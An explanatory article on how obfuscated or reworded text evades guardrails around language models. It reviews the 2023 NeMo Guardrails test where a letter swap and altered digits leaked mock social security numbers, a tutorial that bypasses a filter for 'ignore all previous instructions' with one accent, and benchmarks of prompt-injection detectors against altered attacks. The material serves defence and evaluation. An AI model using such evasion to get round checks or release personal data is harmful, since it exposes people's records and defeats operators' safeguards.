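# How obfuscated text gets past programmable guardrails for language models, and what personal data leaks as a result

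## How programmable guardrails read text

A guardrail is a check that allows, blocks or changes what goes into or comes out of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The check runs outside the model. Companies use guardrails to keep a support bot on its subject, refuse dangerous requests, and stop the bot from giving out personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person (many sources write PII, for personally identifiable information). A programmable guardrail framework is software that lets developers write and combine these checks. One example is NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, whose *Overview* describes it as an open-source Python package for blocking, altering or validating what users write and what models answer.

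Such checks are known to be vulnerable to obfuscation, which means changing how a text is written in a way that a capable reader can still understand. A person can do this by encoding the text in another notation or replacing some of its characters. Language models are often better at reading the result than the checks around them, and a check that no longer recognises a text will let it pass.

### One question through the system

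Suppose a shop runs a support bot, and a customer asks, "Can I still return a kettle I bought three weeks ago?" The shop's application sends the message to NeMo Guardrails, which sits between the application and the model. The framework's checks are called rails, and each runs at a set point. Input rails run first, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. They inspect the message before the model receives it and can allow, alter or reject it. The kettle question contains no personal data and no hostile instruction, so it goes through unchanged.

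The model has no information about this shop's returns policy, so the system searches a knowledge base for relevant passages, or chunks, to add to the prompt with the question. Retrieval rails inspect the chunks before the system adds them. Suppose the search finds the returns policy, a warranty page and an old, misfiled complaint containing another customer's nine-digit US social security number. A retrieval rail with a pattern that matches the number drops the complaint and keeps the rest, so the model never receives the number and cannot repeat it.

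The model now writes a reply from the question and the two remaining chunks. Output rails check the reply before the customer sees it, and can allow, edit or block it. Here they detect no problems, so the customer receives the reply, which tells her how long she has to return the kettle.

Two more types of rail exist. Dialog rails match a message to an intent the developer has defined and use that intent to guide the next step of the conversation. Execution rails validate the inputs and outputs of any tool the bot uses, such as a lookup in the order database.

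The developer decides how much of this a given system has. NeMo Guardrails was at version 0.24.1 in November 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, and NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 33 built-in rails. These provide 78 ready-made flows: 32 for input, 35 for output and 11 for retrieval. Many connect to other companies' detection services. The framework has two engines, LLMRails and IORails. LLMRails runs every type of rail. IORails is faster but has no retrieval step, so the shop's bot would run on LLMRails. Because of all these options, any test of NeMo Guardrails is a test of one configuration, with whatever checks the tester switched on.

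### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is a rule-based filter, which looks for fixed words or patterns. Developers usually write the patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings of characters. For social security numbers, NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* gives this one:

`\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}`

The sign `\d` stands for any digit, and the number in braces is how many digits must come in a row. The pattern matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, anywhere in the text. In NVIDIA's example, the input is "my SSN is 123-45-6789". The rail finds the number and returns a record of the match, the original text and the pattern responsible. On input, the bot then answers "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and processing ends. On output, the customer gets the same sentence in place of the model's reply. On retrieval, the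 rail removes the matching chunk and no refusal is shown.

The rail checks only the shape of the text. A spare-part number with the same arrangement of digits and hyphens as a social security number sets it off, while a real social security number typed without hyphens does not. NVIDIA points out that a whole-word pattern for "password" likewise matches neither "passwords" nor "mypassword". Red Hat, a software company that ships the framework in its own products, uses such a keyword in *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, and its test message "Here is my password for the system" fails the check. "I forgot my password", probably one of the most common messages to a support desk, would fail too.

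In exchange, the filter takes very little computation to run because it needs no model or outside service. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails for simulated household robots and found that purely rule-based designs added almost no overhead.

Names, unlike card numbers, have no fixed format, so finding them requires entity recognition, which uses the surrounding words to decide whether "Smith" is a person or a trade. The NeMo rails for this use Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, and a general-purpose English language-processing model. The developer lists the types of entity to look for, such as persons, email addresses or phone numbers. Presidio gives each match a confidence score, and the rail acts on matches that reach a threshold. The default threshold is 0.2, according to NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration*,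 whose sample configuration raises it to 0.6. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (harmless texts that the rail blocks) but misses more real names.

The developer also chooses what happens when the rail finds sensitive data. In "detect" mode, the bot refuses the message. In "mask" mode, the rail hides the sensitive part and processing continues. In Red Hat's test of detect mode, the rail blocks "My name is John Smith" and passes "What is the capital of France?" Masking suits a shop better, since it probably wouldn't want to refuse every customer who gives a name. Presidio and the regular expressions both run locally, without calling a large language model.

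A trained detector is a model that has learned from many examples of permitted and prohibited text to sort new text into the two classes. It does not need a list of patterns or entities. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, that trained detectors catch more complex patterns than rules can and generalise better to new attacks, but need training data and computing power.

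The time a detector takes varies a good deal with its design. A small detector in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 38 milliseconds per request for its own components and 53 on average from end to end, though the slowest one in a hundred requests took at least 326. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds on a single graphics card for detectors with seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Writing out the reasoning takes much longer. In *RealGuard* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter detector that does so before giving its verdict needed 792 milliseconds, while RealGuard itself, which is the same size but keeps its reasoning internal, needed 57 and was slightly more accurate.

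The last kind of check uses a language model to judge the text. NeMo's self-check rails paste the customer's message into a prompt that asks whether the message should be blocked, then block or allow it based on the model's yes or no answer. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* offers a short prompt and a longer, more robust one that lists reasons to block a message, including requests for personal information and "garbled language". The longer prompt takes more time and uses more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers bill for. How well the check works depends on how well the judging model follows the prompt. A hostile message may also contain instructions for the judging model. This is a form of prompt injection, the use of text to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend.

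Each self-check adds a model call. For scale, the call that classifies a customer's "Hello!" in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* took 0.48 seconds and used 524 tokens. Red Hat suggests running the checks on a smaller, faster model than the one that answers customers, but warns that smaller models may judge complex content less accurately.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports the combined overhead of several checks. NVIDIA ran 215 conversations through a company-information bot, adding trained detectors one layer at a time. One layer checks for jailbreaks, which are requests written to make a model drop its safety rules.

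| Checks in place | Average reply time | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions to the model only) | 0.91 s | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 83.0% |
| The same, plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89.1% |
| The same, plus topic control | 1.44 s | 98.9% |

Half a second is a small delay for the gain. But NVIDIA wrote the policies, built the test set and sells the detectors, and it doesn't mention disguised messages in its account. The 98.9% figure measures how well the layers handle the kinds of violations NVIDIA thought to include.

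### What a program sees

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software now follows, assigns a number called a code point to each of well over 100,000 characters from the world's writing systems. The Latin capital A is U+0041, and the Greek capital alpha is U+0391. The two look the same in most typefaces, but a program that compares strings compares their code points, so it treats them as different characters, just like A and Q.

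The same visible letter can also be encoded in more than one way. The é in "café" may be a single code point or a plain e followed by a code point for the accent, so the word can have four or five code points and look the same on screen. A filter that searches for one sequence will miss the other unless it first converts both to one standard form, a step known as normalisation. Some code points display nothing. Unicode allows these variations because it has to serve Greek as well as English and keep old documents readable.

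Language models instead read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits each message into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of training text. Common words end up as single tokens, while strings that rarely appear in the training text stay in small pieces.

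Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) measured this effect in *Broken-Token*. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o split 613 characters of a famous English speech into 128 tokens. After they disguised the passage with a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another, it had the same number of characters but came to 294 tokens.

A model can often still understand the broken-up version because its training text included misspellings, many scripts and plenty of encoded material, and it learned how these relate to ordinary writing. A detector trained on a narrower range of text may have seen little of that, and a regular expression isn't trained at all. Zychlinski and Kainan cite this difference in training data as one cause of the weakness.

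They also use the token count as a defence. The plain passage averages about 4.8 characters per token and the disguised one about 2.1. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, they set a threshold of 2.92 and treat anything below it as obfuscated. They tested this on roughly 120,000 prompts, of which one in six was plain English and the rest were the same prompts in five common encodings. The threshold sorted 99.8% correctly, though that figure is probably too high, because the threshold seems to have been chosen using the same prompts. The check adds little computation, since the system has to tokenize the text anyway, but Chinese and Arabic need a second tokenizer to avoid being mistaken for ciphers. The method detects only that a text is unusual, not what it means, so a shop that blocked everything below the threshold might well turn away customers who paste in tracking codes or error messages.

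### Where the check and the model part ways

In the following cases, the check fails because it and the model interpret the same text differently. The check compares code points, or applies what it learned from ordinary prose, and finds nothing prohibited, while the model recovers the meaning and acts on it. An early public example is the 2023 test of NeMo Guardrails, in which swapping letters was enough to expose personal data.

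Spam filters and web firewalls had this problem long before language models existed. Spammers misspelled the words that mail filters looked for, knowing that people would still understand them. Web firewalls search incoming requests for signs of attack, so attackers encoded their requests in ways that the firewall didn't detect but the web server behind it would decode and execute. A web server follows a fixed set of decoding rules, but a language model doesn't, so nobody can list every way of writing that it can interpret. That range also tends to grow as models improve.

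Among the four kinds of check, those that process text more like the answering model also tend to cost more. A regular expression costs almost nothing to run but is the least similar to the model. A language model used as a judge is the most similar, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. Using a smaller model as the judge saves money but makes the check somewhat less similar to the answering model.

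Obfuscation can happen in the input or the output. In the input, the user disguises the request, and the input rail has to recognise it. The model must be able to undo the disguise, which limits the user's options somewhat. In the output, the model disguises its reply at the user's request. Suppose the complaint with the social security number had slipped past the retrieval rail, and a user persuaded the bot to give the number in another notation. The output rail would search the reply for three digits, two digits and four digits, find no match, and pass it. The user could then decode the number with a computer and no time limit, so even a rail that can read everything the model can read may miss something.

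Some of a model's text gets past the output rails without being obfuscated. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* notes that on both engines the output rails check only the final answer. If an application displays or stores the reasoning, it may expose a name that the rail masked in the answer.

A check's performance is measured by its evasion rate, the share of prohibited texts it lets through, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it blocks. Both are needed, because a check that blocks everything has an evasion rate of zero. When prohibited texts are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocked texts are harmless. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are prohibited. A check with an evasion rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% will block 18 prohibited messages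 and about 100 harmless ones. This is a large part of why operators do not tighten their filters until no prohibited text gets through.

Papers often call the evasion rate "attack success rate", but the two can differ. In their survey, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the text passes the guardrail and the model then produces something harmful. In the household-robot benchmark, an average of 40% of unsafe instructions got past one trained detector, but only 20% led to harm in the simulator, compared with 48% without a guardrail. The robot sometimes refused or failed at the task. Replies containing personal data are different, because the user has the data once the output rail passes the text.

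## The 2023 test of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails on personal data

In 2023 Robust Intelligence, a company that sold security software for AI systems, wrote an output rail to keep personal data out of a bot's replies and then tried to get past it. The company used version 0.1.0 of NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA had released that April, and described the results in two posts.

The first post, Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), appeared on 31 May and dealt with keeping a bot on topic. The testers used one of NVIDIA's sample bots, which was meant to answer questions about a US government jobs report and decline everything else. They eventually got it to discuss the Franco-Prussian War and the plot of the *Back to the Future* films. The bot also behaved very differently from one restart to the next, and the testers could not tell whether the rails, the model or both were responsible.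 This variability is a reason to treat the second post, on personal data, with caution. That post describes individual exchanges and gives no count of attempts, so readers cannot calculate an evasion rate from it.

### An invented table and a home-made rail

Robust Intelligence made up a table of employee records and gave it to the bot as a knowledge base. One column held a nine-digit number for each employee, standing in for a US social security number. The testers labelled this column "IIP" so that any built-in safeguards the model had against disclosing personal data would not interfere with the test.

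This isolates the rail, but it also removes a layer of protection that a real system would probably have. NVIDIA's paper on the framework, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), advises developers to combine programmable rails with the model's built-in safety training rather than rely on the rails alone, especially for safety. The paper came out in October, some months after the test. But many columns in company databases have cryptic names, so a model failing to recognize social security numbers is a realistic problem.

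NeMo had no rail for personal data at the time. The five sample applications that Rebedea and colleagues list cover keeping to a topic, moderating replies, checking facts, calling outside services safely and resisting jailbreaks. The testers therefore had to write their own rail. In NeMo, a developer writes an action, a Python function that can read the bot's last message and return a result, then calls it from a script in Colang, the framework's own language, which specifies what the bot should do with the result. NVIDIA supplied the framework, but the testers' function determined what counted as personal data. The testers wrote that they were new to the product and that their rail was a best effort but might not be the best that NeMo could offer.

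### Three versions of the rail

The first version of the rail searched each reply for the word "IIP", so it would block a reply such as "Her IIP is 123-45-6789". According to Robust Intelligence, it worked on simple questions. But when the testers asked the bot to rewrite some characters in its answer, the rail let the personal data through.

This rail was weaker than the trick suggests, because it searched for the name of the column and ignored the number. A reply that gave all nine digits undisguised would also have passed if it left out the word "IIP". The bot's fact-checking rail didn't help, because it tests whether a reply agrees with the knowledge base, and a correctly leaked number passes that test.

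For the second version, the testers added a regular expression that matched nine-digit numbers in the column's format. This was an improvement, because the rail could now detect a number regardless of the words around it. But when the testers asked for the number in a changed form, it no longer matched the pattern, and the rail didn't block it.

Three of the digits in that reply came from a different employee's number, and the other six contained a mistake. The rail failed because it should have blocked the reply, but a user who trusted the reply would still have had the wrong number. The testers thought further questions might correct the errors, but a real user would have had no table to check the answer against and no easy way to know it was wrong.

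The third version added a language model to judge whether each reply contained any information about employees' IIP numbers. It followed the design of NeMo's fact-checking rail, which puts a passage of evidence and the bot's reply into a prompt and asks for a yes or no on whether the evidence supports the reply. When the testers asked for part of a number, the bot correctly gave the last four digits of one employee's IIP number, and the judge failed to detect them, although this version should have handled rewritten text best of the three.

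The last four digits of a social security number are worth protecting because many American businesses ask for them to confirm a caller's identity. Knowing them also cuts the possible values of the nine-digit number from a billion to 100,000. They are hard to recognise because on their own they look like a year or a telephone extension. A pattern that blocked every group of four digits would block many harmless replies, so the judge had to identify these four as part of a particular person's number.

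It is unclear how much obfuscation contributed to this failure. The bot seems to have given out less of the number than the rail was meant to catch, rather than the whole number in disguise. The judge may also just have been weak. The testers admitted that their prompt might have been poor, and the rail they copied made mistakes even on ordinary text. Rebedea and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 80% on a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, where guessing would score 50%.

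Robust Intelligence had also tried NVIDIA's fact-checking rail on a made-up catalogue of 50 phone plans. The bot offered a customer "plan 55", which did not exist, with more data than any plan in the catalogue and a higher price. The rail passed this answer, even though nothing in the exchange was disguised. NVIDIA attributed the failure to the difficulty of checking many facts in a single query. So the third version shows that one model-based check from 2023 missed a fragment, but it is weak evidence of how a stronger judge would do.

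### How the test became a "data leak"

Most readers learned of the test from the Financial Times article *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). It reported that the researchers told NVIDIA's system to swap the letter "I" with "J", which prompted it to release personally identifiable information from a database. The article mentions that the researchers used their own data sets, but not that the people in the table were fictional or that the researchers had written the rail themselves. A reader would naturally assume that NVIDIA had shipped a safeguard for personal data and that real records had got past it.

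The newspaper does not explain why swapping two letters would release anything. The most likely explanation, inferred from comparing its account with the testers' post, is that the swap defeated the first version of the rail. With the letters changed, "IIP" becomes "JJP", and a search for "IIP" finds nothing. The swap cannot have disguised the numbers, which contain no letters. If so, the most widely reported detail of the test concerns a search for one three-letter word, which the testers later replaced with a better method.

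Ars Technica republished the story, and Slashdot's *Nvidia's AI Software Tricked Into Leaking Data* (2023) had shared that version by 9 June. The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* also reported the letter swap and described the method as prompt injection, again without mentioning the invented data.

A later legal commentary on JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms, discussed the test alongside a real incident in March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT exposed users' queries and personal information. It raised the question of whether "the NVIDIA and OpenAI data leaks" had been preventable. Technology Law's *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data* concludes that guardrails may fall short, especially when a model is "trained on" unsanitised data. But the bot in the test looked up records in the employee table, which had not been used to train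 the model. The mistake makes the problem look harder to fix than it was, because a company can delete a column from a table in minutes, while removing information from a trained model is much harder.

### What NVIDIA had promised, and what the testers sold

In NVIDIA's launch announcement, *Right on Track*, Cohen told businesses that the software included all the code, examples and documentation they needed to add safety to applications that generate text. The documentation was more cautious. As Robust Intelligence acknowledged in the first post, NVIDIA warned there that its examples were meant as demonstrations of how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and strongly recommended strengthening them.

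Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research and the author of the announcement, told the Financial Times that the framework was a "starting point". He said the testers had identified further steps that a production application would need, and that NVIDIA had received no other reports of the software malfunctioning. He declined to say how many businesses were using it, so the lack of other reports is hard to interpret.

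After the newspaper asked for comment, NVIDIA told the testers that it had fixed one of the root causes. Neither company said publicly which one. The testers had also complained about bots leaving their topic and making things up, so the fix may have had nothing to do with personal data. Later that year, NVIDIA released version 0.6.0, which added the Presidio rails for sensitive data and replaced the original sample bots with a single new one. As late as version 0.12.0, in early 2025, the project page, NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, still advised against using the software in production.

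Robust Intelligence, which ran the tests, had a commercial interest in the results. It sold a competing product, AI Firewall, and the first post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The company also advised its clients to avoid NVIDIA's software. As a competitor, it had little reason to spend weeks writing the best possible rail for NeMo. This matters a good deal for any claim about how well NeMo could protect personal data, but much less for the narrower finding that these three checks missed these three replies, because anyone who understands the checks can follow why.

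The testers mainly concluded that rails and firewalls, however well designed and including their own product, should not replace a trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point in a system beyond which data or instructions are not trusted and access is enforced. The testers built the employee bot to illustrate a design they advised against, and they recommended keeping personal data out of the bot's knowledge base.

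NVIDIA agreed with them on this. Its *Security Guidelines* tell developers to treat a language model as if it were a web browser under the user's complete control, and to consider whether they would put a resource directly on the internet before giving the model access to it. Few companies would put a table of social security numbers there. The guidelines also call for checking the results of outside services for private information before the model receives them. At that stage the model has not had a chance to rewrite a social security number, so the number is still in its original format and even a simple pattern is fairly likely to find it.

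Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in October 2024 and used its work in a product called AI Defense. Developers can now run AI Defense inside NeMo Guardrails through an integration that Cisco built.

### The same verdict for the same information

Robust Intelligence proposed three requirements for any guardrail. It should respond correctly and consistently to the same prompt over time, users should not be able to get around it by exploiting the memory of the conversation, and it should work equally well on different versions of a prompt or reply that convey the same information. The testers called the last of these "intent idempotency", after the computing term for an operation that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. In their example, a check for abusive language should react to an insult whether it is spelled normally or has a symbol in place of one of its letters.

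The requirement is useful because a developer can test it. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give a formal version for detectors that score the safety of a model's replies. Let *G* be the detector, *a*₀ a reply, and *A* a set of paraphrases with the same meaning. The detector meets the requirement if

label(*G*(*a*)) = label(*G*(*a*₀)) for every *a* in *A*

where the label is "safe" or "unsafe", depending on which side of 0.5 the score falls. If even one paraphrase gets a different label, the detector has failed on that reply.

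Pinneri and Louizos tested six open detectors this way, using a language model to write the paraphrases and discard any that changed the meaning. In one example, the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 (safe), while another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", scored 0.41 (unsafe). Fewer than 1% of the replies that a detector had confidently labelled safe had a paraphrase that changed the label, compared with 36% to 75% of those confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the detector.

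That is the worse direction for a defender, although the figures are probably rough. Several are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75%, which suggests that few replies fell into the unsafe group. The model that vetted the paraphrases was also unreliable. At its basic setting, human raters agreed with only 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, and agreement reached 92% only at a setting so strict that the model rejected nearly everything. Some labels may therefore have changed correctly because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Still, the paraphrases were ordinary rewordings in readable English and were not meant to deceive the detectors.

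Pinneri and Louizos calculated one target score from the scores a detector gave to a set of paraphrases, then trained the detector to move each score towards that target. This cut the average rate of changed labels by about 58%, and accuracy on a separate test rose for five of the six detectors.

The choice of target mattered a lot. Using the plain average made the detectors very consistent, partly because they drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A check that passes every text meets the consistency requirement, since its verdict never changes with the wording, so consistency is useful only when the check is also accurate.

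The requirement also doesn't apply equally well to all three versions of the personal-data rail. The word match clearly violated it, as did the number pattern, even allowing for the wrong digits. But the last four digits of a number don't convey the same information as all nine, so a rail could satisfy the requirement and still release those four. To prevent that, a developer has to decide how much of a number counts as personal data and whether the rail should keep track of what it has already let through. Otherwise, a patient user could collect a number in pieces, and the testers doubted that any rail could stop someone determined enough.

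Robust Intelligence also expected the problem to get worse as models improved. It noticed that the bot made more errors on more complicated requests, as it did with the wrong digits, and argued that a better model would follow the attacker's instructions more accurately. This is hard to dispute for the word match and the number pattern, because those checks stay the same when a company upgrades its bot, while the bot gets better at rewriting its answers.

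The argument is weaker for a check that uses a language model, because the company can upgrade that model too, although the new one would still need to recognise whatever the bot had learned to write. A better bot might also refuse more of these requests. The testers did not discuss that possibility, and renaming the column had made such refusals less likely in their test.

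## Keyword rules and trained detectors compared

Robust Intelligence's first rail searched for a single word, and developers still start with something similar. A tutorial Red Hat published in September 2026 on building input rails in NeMo Guardrails begins with a search for one phrase, moves on to a long list of patterns and ends with a trained detector. All three rails look for prompt injection rather than personal data, but someone who can override a bot's instructions may be able to make it hand over records that those instructions protect.

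The tutorial doesn't connect its rails to a language model, so readers can run everything on a laptop. The results show which messages each rail lets through, but not what a bot would do with them.

### Thirteen prompts

The first rail searches for "ignore all previous instructions" in upper or lower case. It blocks a message that contains the phrase and asks for a spam email. When Rob Geada, the tutorial's author, adds an accent to one letter, the rail allows the message. The accent changes the code points, so the phrase no longer matches, although a human reader would probably take it for a typo. Stripping accents before the search would prevent this particular failure.

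Geada's second rail has 35 patterns, which cover attempts to cancel the bot's instructions, extract its hidden prompt or give it a new personality, along with the names of some well-known jailbreaks. Most of the patterns allow for several wordings, but their keywords are in plain letters, so the accented message would have got past this list too.

The third rail uses Protect AI v2, a free detector from the security company Protect AI. It has about 200 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and took roughly 90 milliseconds per message on Geada's laptop. Geada tried the pattern list and the detector on the same 13 prompts:

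| Type of prompt | Number | Pattern list correct | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obvious attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reworded attacks | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Innocent questions that resemble attacks | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 12 |

The pattern list blocks harmless messages and misses attacks because it checks only their wording. One pattern, meant to stop people from switching the bot into an imaginary unrestricted mode, matches the word "enter", then any text, then "mode". It also matches a question from someone trying to enter recovery mode on a laptop. Another pattern blocks a user who wants to turn off a webcam filter. An attacker who asks for the hidden prompt in words that Geada didn't list gets through.

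The detector's one mistake was to allow a message asking the bot to play an AI without filters. The message is closer to a jailbreak than a prompt injection, and Protect AI does not claim that this version detects jailbreaks.

The accented message is not among the 13 prompts, and Geada ran it only against the first rail. The tutorial therefore shows that obfuscation defeats a phrase search and that a detector copes well with rewording, but not that the detector resists obfuscation. A reader could easily assume it does, because Geada gives the accented message as the reason for moving on to something more sophisticated. Geada also warns that 13 prompts are too few for any meaningful conclusion.

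### The same rails on a larger test

Two days later, Geada published results for the same pattern list and detector on a much larger benchmark, in Red Hat's *evaluating llm guardrail configs locally with evalhub* (2026). The benchmark combines several public collections of prompts, each prompt labeled as an attack or harmless.

| | Pattern list | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed (evasion rate) | 83.5% | 17.7% |
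| Harmless prompts blocked (false positive rate) | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| All prompts sorted correctly | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Median time per prompt | 14 ms | 45 ms |

The figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a rail that blocked everything would have been right more often than the pattern list. Geada describes the list as barely better than a coin flip, which arguably overstates its performance.

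The larger test confirms the result from the 13 prompts on reworded attacks, but not the one on false positives. In the tutorial, the pattern list blocked four of the six harmless prompts, because Geada had picked four that would set it off. On the benchmark, it blocked about one in thirty harmless prompts. For most users, the main problem with such a list is how few attacks it stops, rather than its false positives.

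Red Hat still considers patterns useful as a fast first layer, with the detector behind them. A message then has to pass both rails, so adding the patterns can only lower the evasion rate and raise the false positive rate. This works best with a few narrow patterns. The tutorial's list would be a poor choice because it wrongly blocks the laptop owner's message before the detector runs.

The detector's 82% catch rate also depends a good deal on the test. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports that Protect AI v2 caught 37% of 60 human-written injections from another public collection. Detectors tend to do best on attacks that resemble their training data, and Red Hat does not report whether Protect AI v2 was trained on any of the benchmark's prompts. The benchmark also has no separate results for disguised text.

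### Six detectors before and after alteration

The main evidence on disguised text comes from *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025). Four of the five authors work at Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The researchers altered the characters of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections, each in twelve ways, and sent the results to six detectors. One detector, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a commercial service, and the other five are models that anyone can download.

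The table compares each detector's evasion rate on plain text with its average over all twelve alterations. A dash means Hackett and colleagues did not test the detector on that kind of attack.

| Detector | Injections missed, plain | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, plain | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
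| NVIDIA NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | – | – | 13% | 73% |
| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | – | – |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |

Azure Prompt Shield and Meta Prompt Guard both miss about 70% of altered injections. Azure's detector also misses about 40% of unaltered ones, while Meta's misses almost none, so alteration accounts for nearly all of Meta's failures but less than half of Azure's.

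The two injection columns do not seem to cover the same texts. The public collection contained 650 attacks, and Hackett and colleagues removed the jailbreaks, leaving 476 injections. But the plain-text percentages match whole numbers of prompts only if the total is 650. For example, Protect AI v2 detected 84.15% in plain text, which is 547 out of 650 but doesn't match any whole number out of 476. The plain-text figures therefore appear to include 174 prompts that the altered set leaves out.

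This makes no difference for Meta's detector, which missed only one of 650 plain attacks. Azure's missed 267. Even if all of those were among the 476, its plain-text evasion rate would have been 56%, still well below 72%. Protect AI v2 missed 103, so its plain-text evasion rate on the 476 could be anywhere from 0% to 22%, and its apparent rise from 16% to 20% may not be real. The same doubt applies to Protect AI v1. The jailbreak columns can be compared because both fit the same 78 prompts.

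Most of the twelve alterations seem to have made attacks easier for Protect AI v2 to catch, which its overall average hides. Two of them got attacks past it at least half the time, but its average evasion rate on the other ten works out to between 4% and 9%, lower than its 16% on plain text.

Protect AI v2 did worse in a second experiment, in which Hackett and colleagues used software that replaces or misspells words, guided by the detector's responses. This is closer to how an adaptive attacker works, studying a particular defence and changing approach in response. Protect AI v2's average evasion rate rose to 68%, and the ranking of the detectors also changed. A low evasion rate against a fixed list of alterations is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against a person who can keep trying.

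Some of these results describe old products. Protect AI released v2 as the successor to v1 in April 2024, a year before the paper came out. Meta now has Prompt Guard 2, which appears in a competitor's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Microsoft can update Azure Prompt Shield without renaming it, so the 2025 figures may not describe the version customers use today. Hackett and colleagues began telling the companies about the weaknesses in February 2024, which gave them over a year to respond before publication. However, Protect AI v2 is the same model Red Hat recommended in September 2026.

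### What a detector learns from disguised examples

Hackett and colleagues tested only attacks, so they report no false positive rates. It is therefore unclear why Protect AI v2 caught so many altered texts. It might recognise the attack despite the disguise, or treat any disguised text as an attack.

Akhi found evidence for the second explanation. In a set of computer-generated prompts, Protect AI v2 caught all 300 disguised attacks but only about 80% of the 323 attacks in plain English. Akhi then wrote 100 more disguised prompts, half hiding an attack and half hiding a harmless instruction. The detector blocked 49 of the 50 attacks and 44 of the 50 harmless prompts.

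Akhi also showed how a detector can end up like this. Starting from the same base model that Protect AI used, Akhi trained a new detector on about 4,200 prompts, none of them disguised. On the 100 disguised prompts, it caught 23% of the attacks and passed 92% of the harmless ones. Akhi then added just 24 disguised or split-up attacks to the training set. The detector now caught 96% of the attacks but passed only 9% of the harmless prompts. It had never seen harmless text in a disguised or split-up form, so it had learned to treat the form itself as a sign of an attack.

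The obvious remedy is to also include harmless disguised text in the training data, which Akhi plans to do next. Akhi's figures may also overstate how often ordinary users would be wrongly flagged. Each test prompt has a phrase leading into the encoded part, and the detector may be reacting partly to that phrase. A customer who pastes in an error log without such a phrase might be flagged less often.

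Other detectors lose less accuracy on obfuscated text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small detector designed with obfuscation in mind. On plain text, it missed 4.1% of harmful messages and blocked 5.3% of harmless ones. On altered versions of the same messages, it missed 12.3% and blocked 13.9%. Both error rates roughly tripled, but the change was far smaller than in Akhi's experiment. An operator choosing a detector should probably ask for both error rates on altered text.

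### From a missed message to a harmful answer

A message that gets past the detector has not yet done any damage. The model behind it still has to recover the meaning and then go along with the request. For a system with no other checks:

share that do harm = share that pass the detector × share of those that the model understands × share of those that it answers harmfully

Hackett and colleagues carefully measured the first factor but barely measured the other two. They put the detectors in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and ran some of their own checks on whether altered prompts still worked, but they give no success rates. They acknowledge this limitation and note that the alterations may have weakened the original attacks.

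*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) provides rough values for the missing factors. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests with the help of a language model, altered each in six ways, and sent the originals and altered versions to five open models with three to nine billion parameters. A much larger model sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful help, safe handling, misunderstanding and unclear. A human checked a random sample of 100 labels and agreed with 93.

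The models gave harmful help in response to 22.9% of the plain requests and 9.9% of the altered ones. Their responses missed the meaning of 24% of the altered requests, compared with almost none of the plain ones. For example, Mistral 7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral AI, responded to an altered request about ransomware with a statement that it had decoded the request, followed by the opening of *Hamlet*.

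Maddula also found that when a model had given harmful help with a plain-text request, altered versions of that request produced harmful help again 38% of the time. The model misunderstood the altered request in 40% of cases and handled it safely in 20%.

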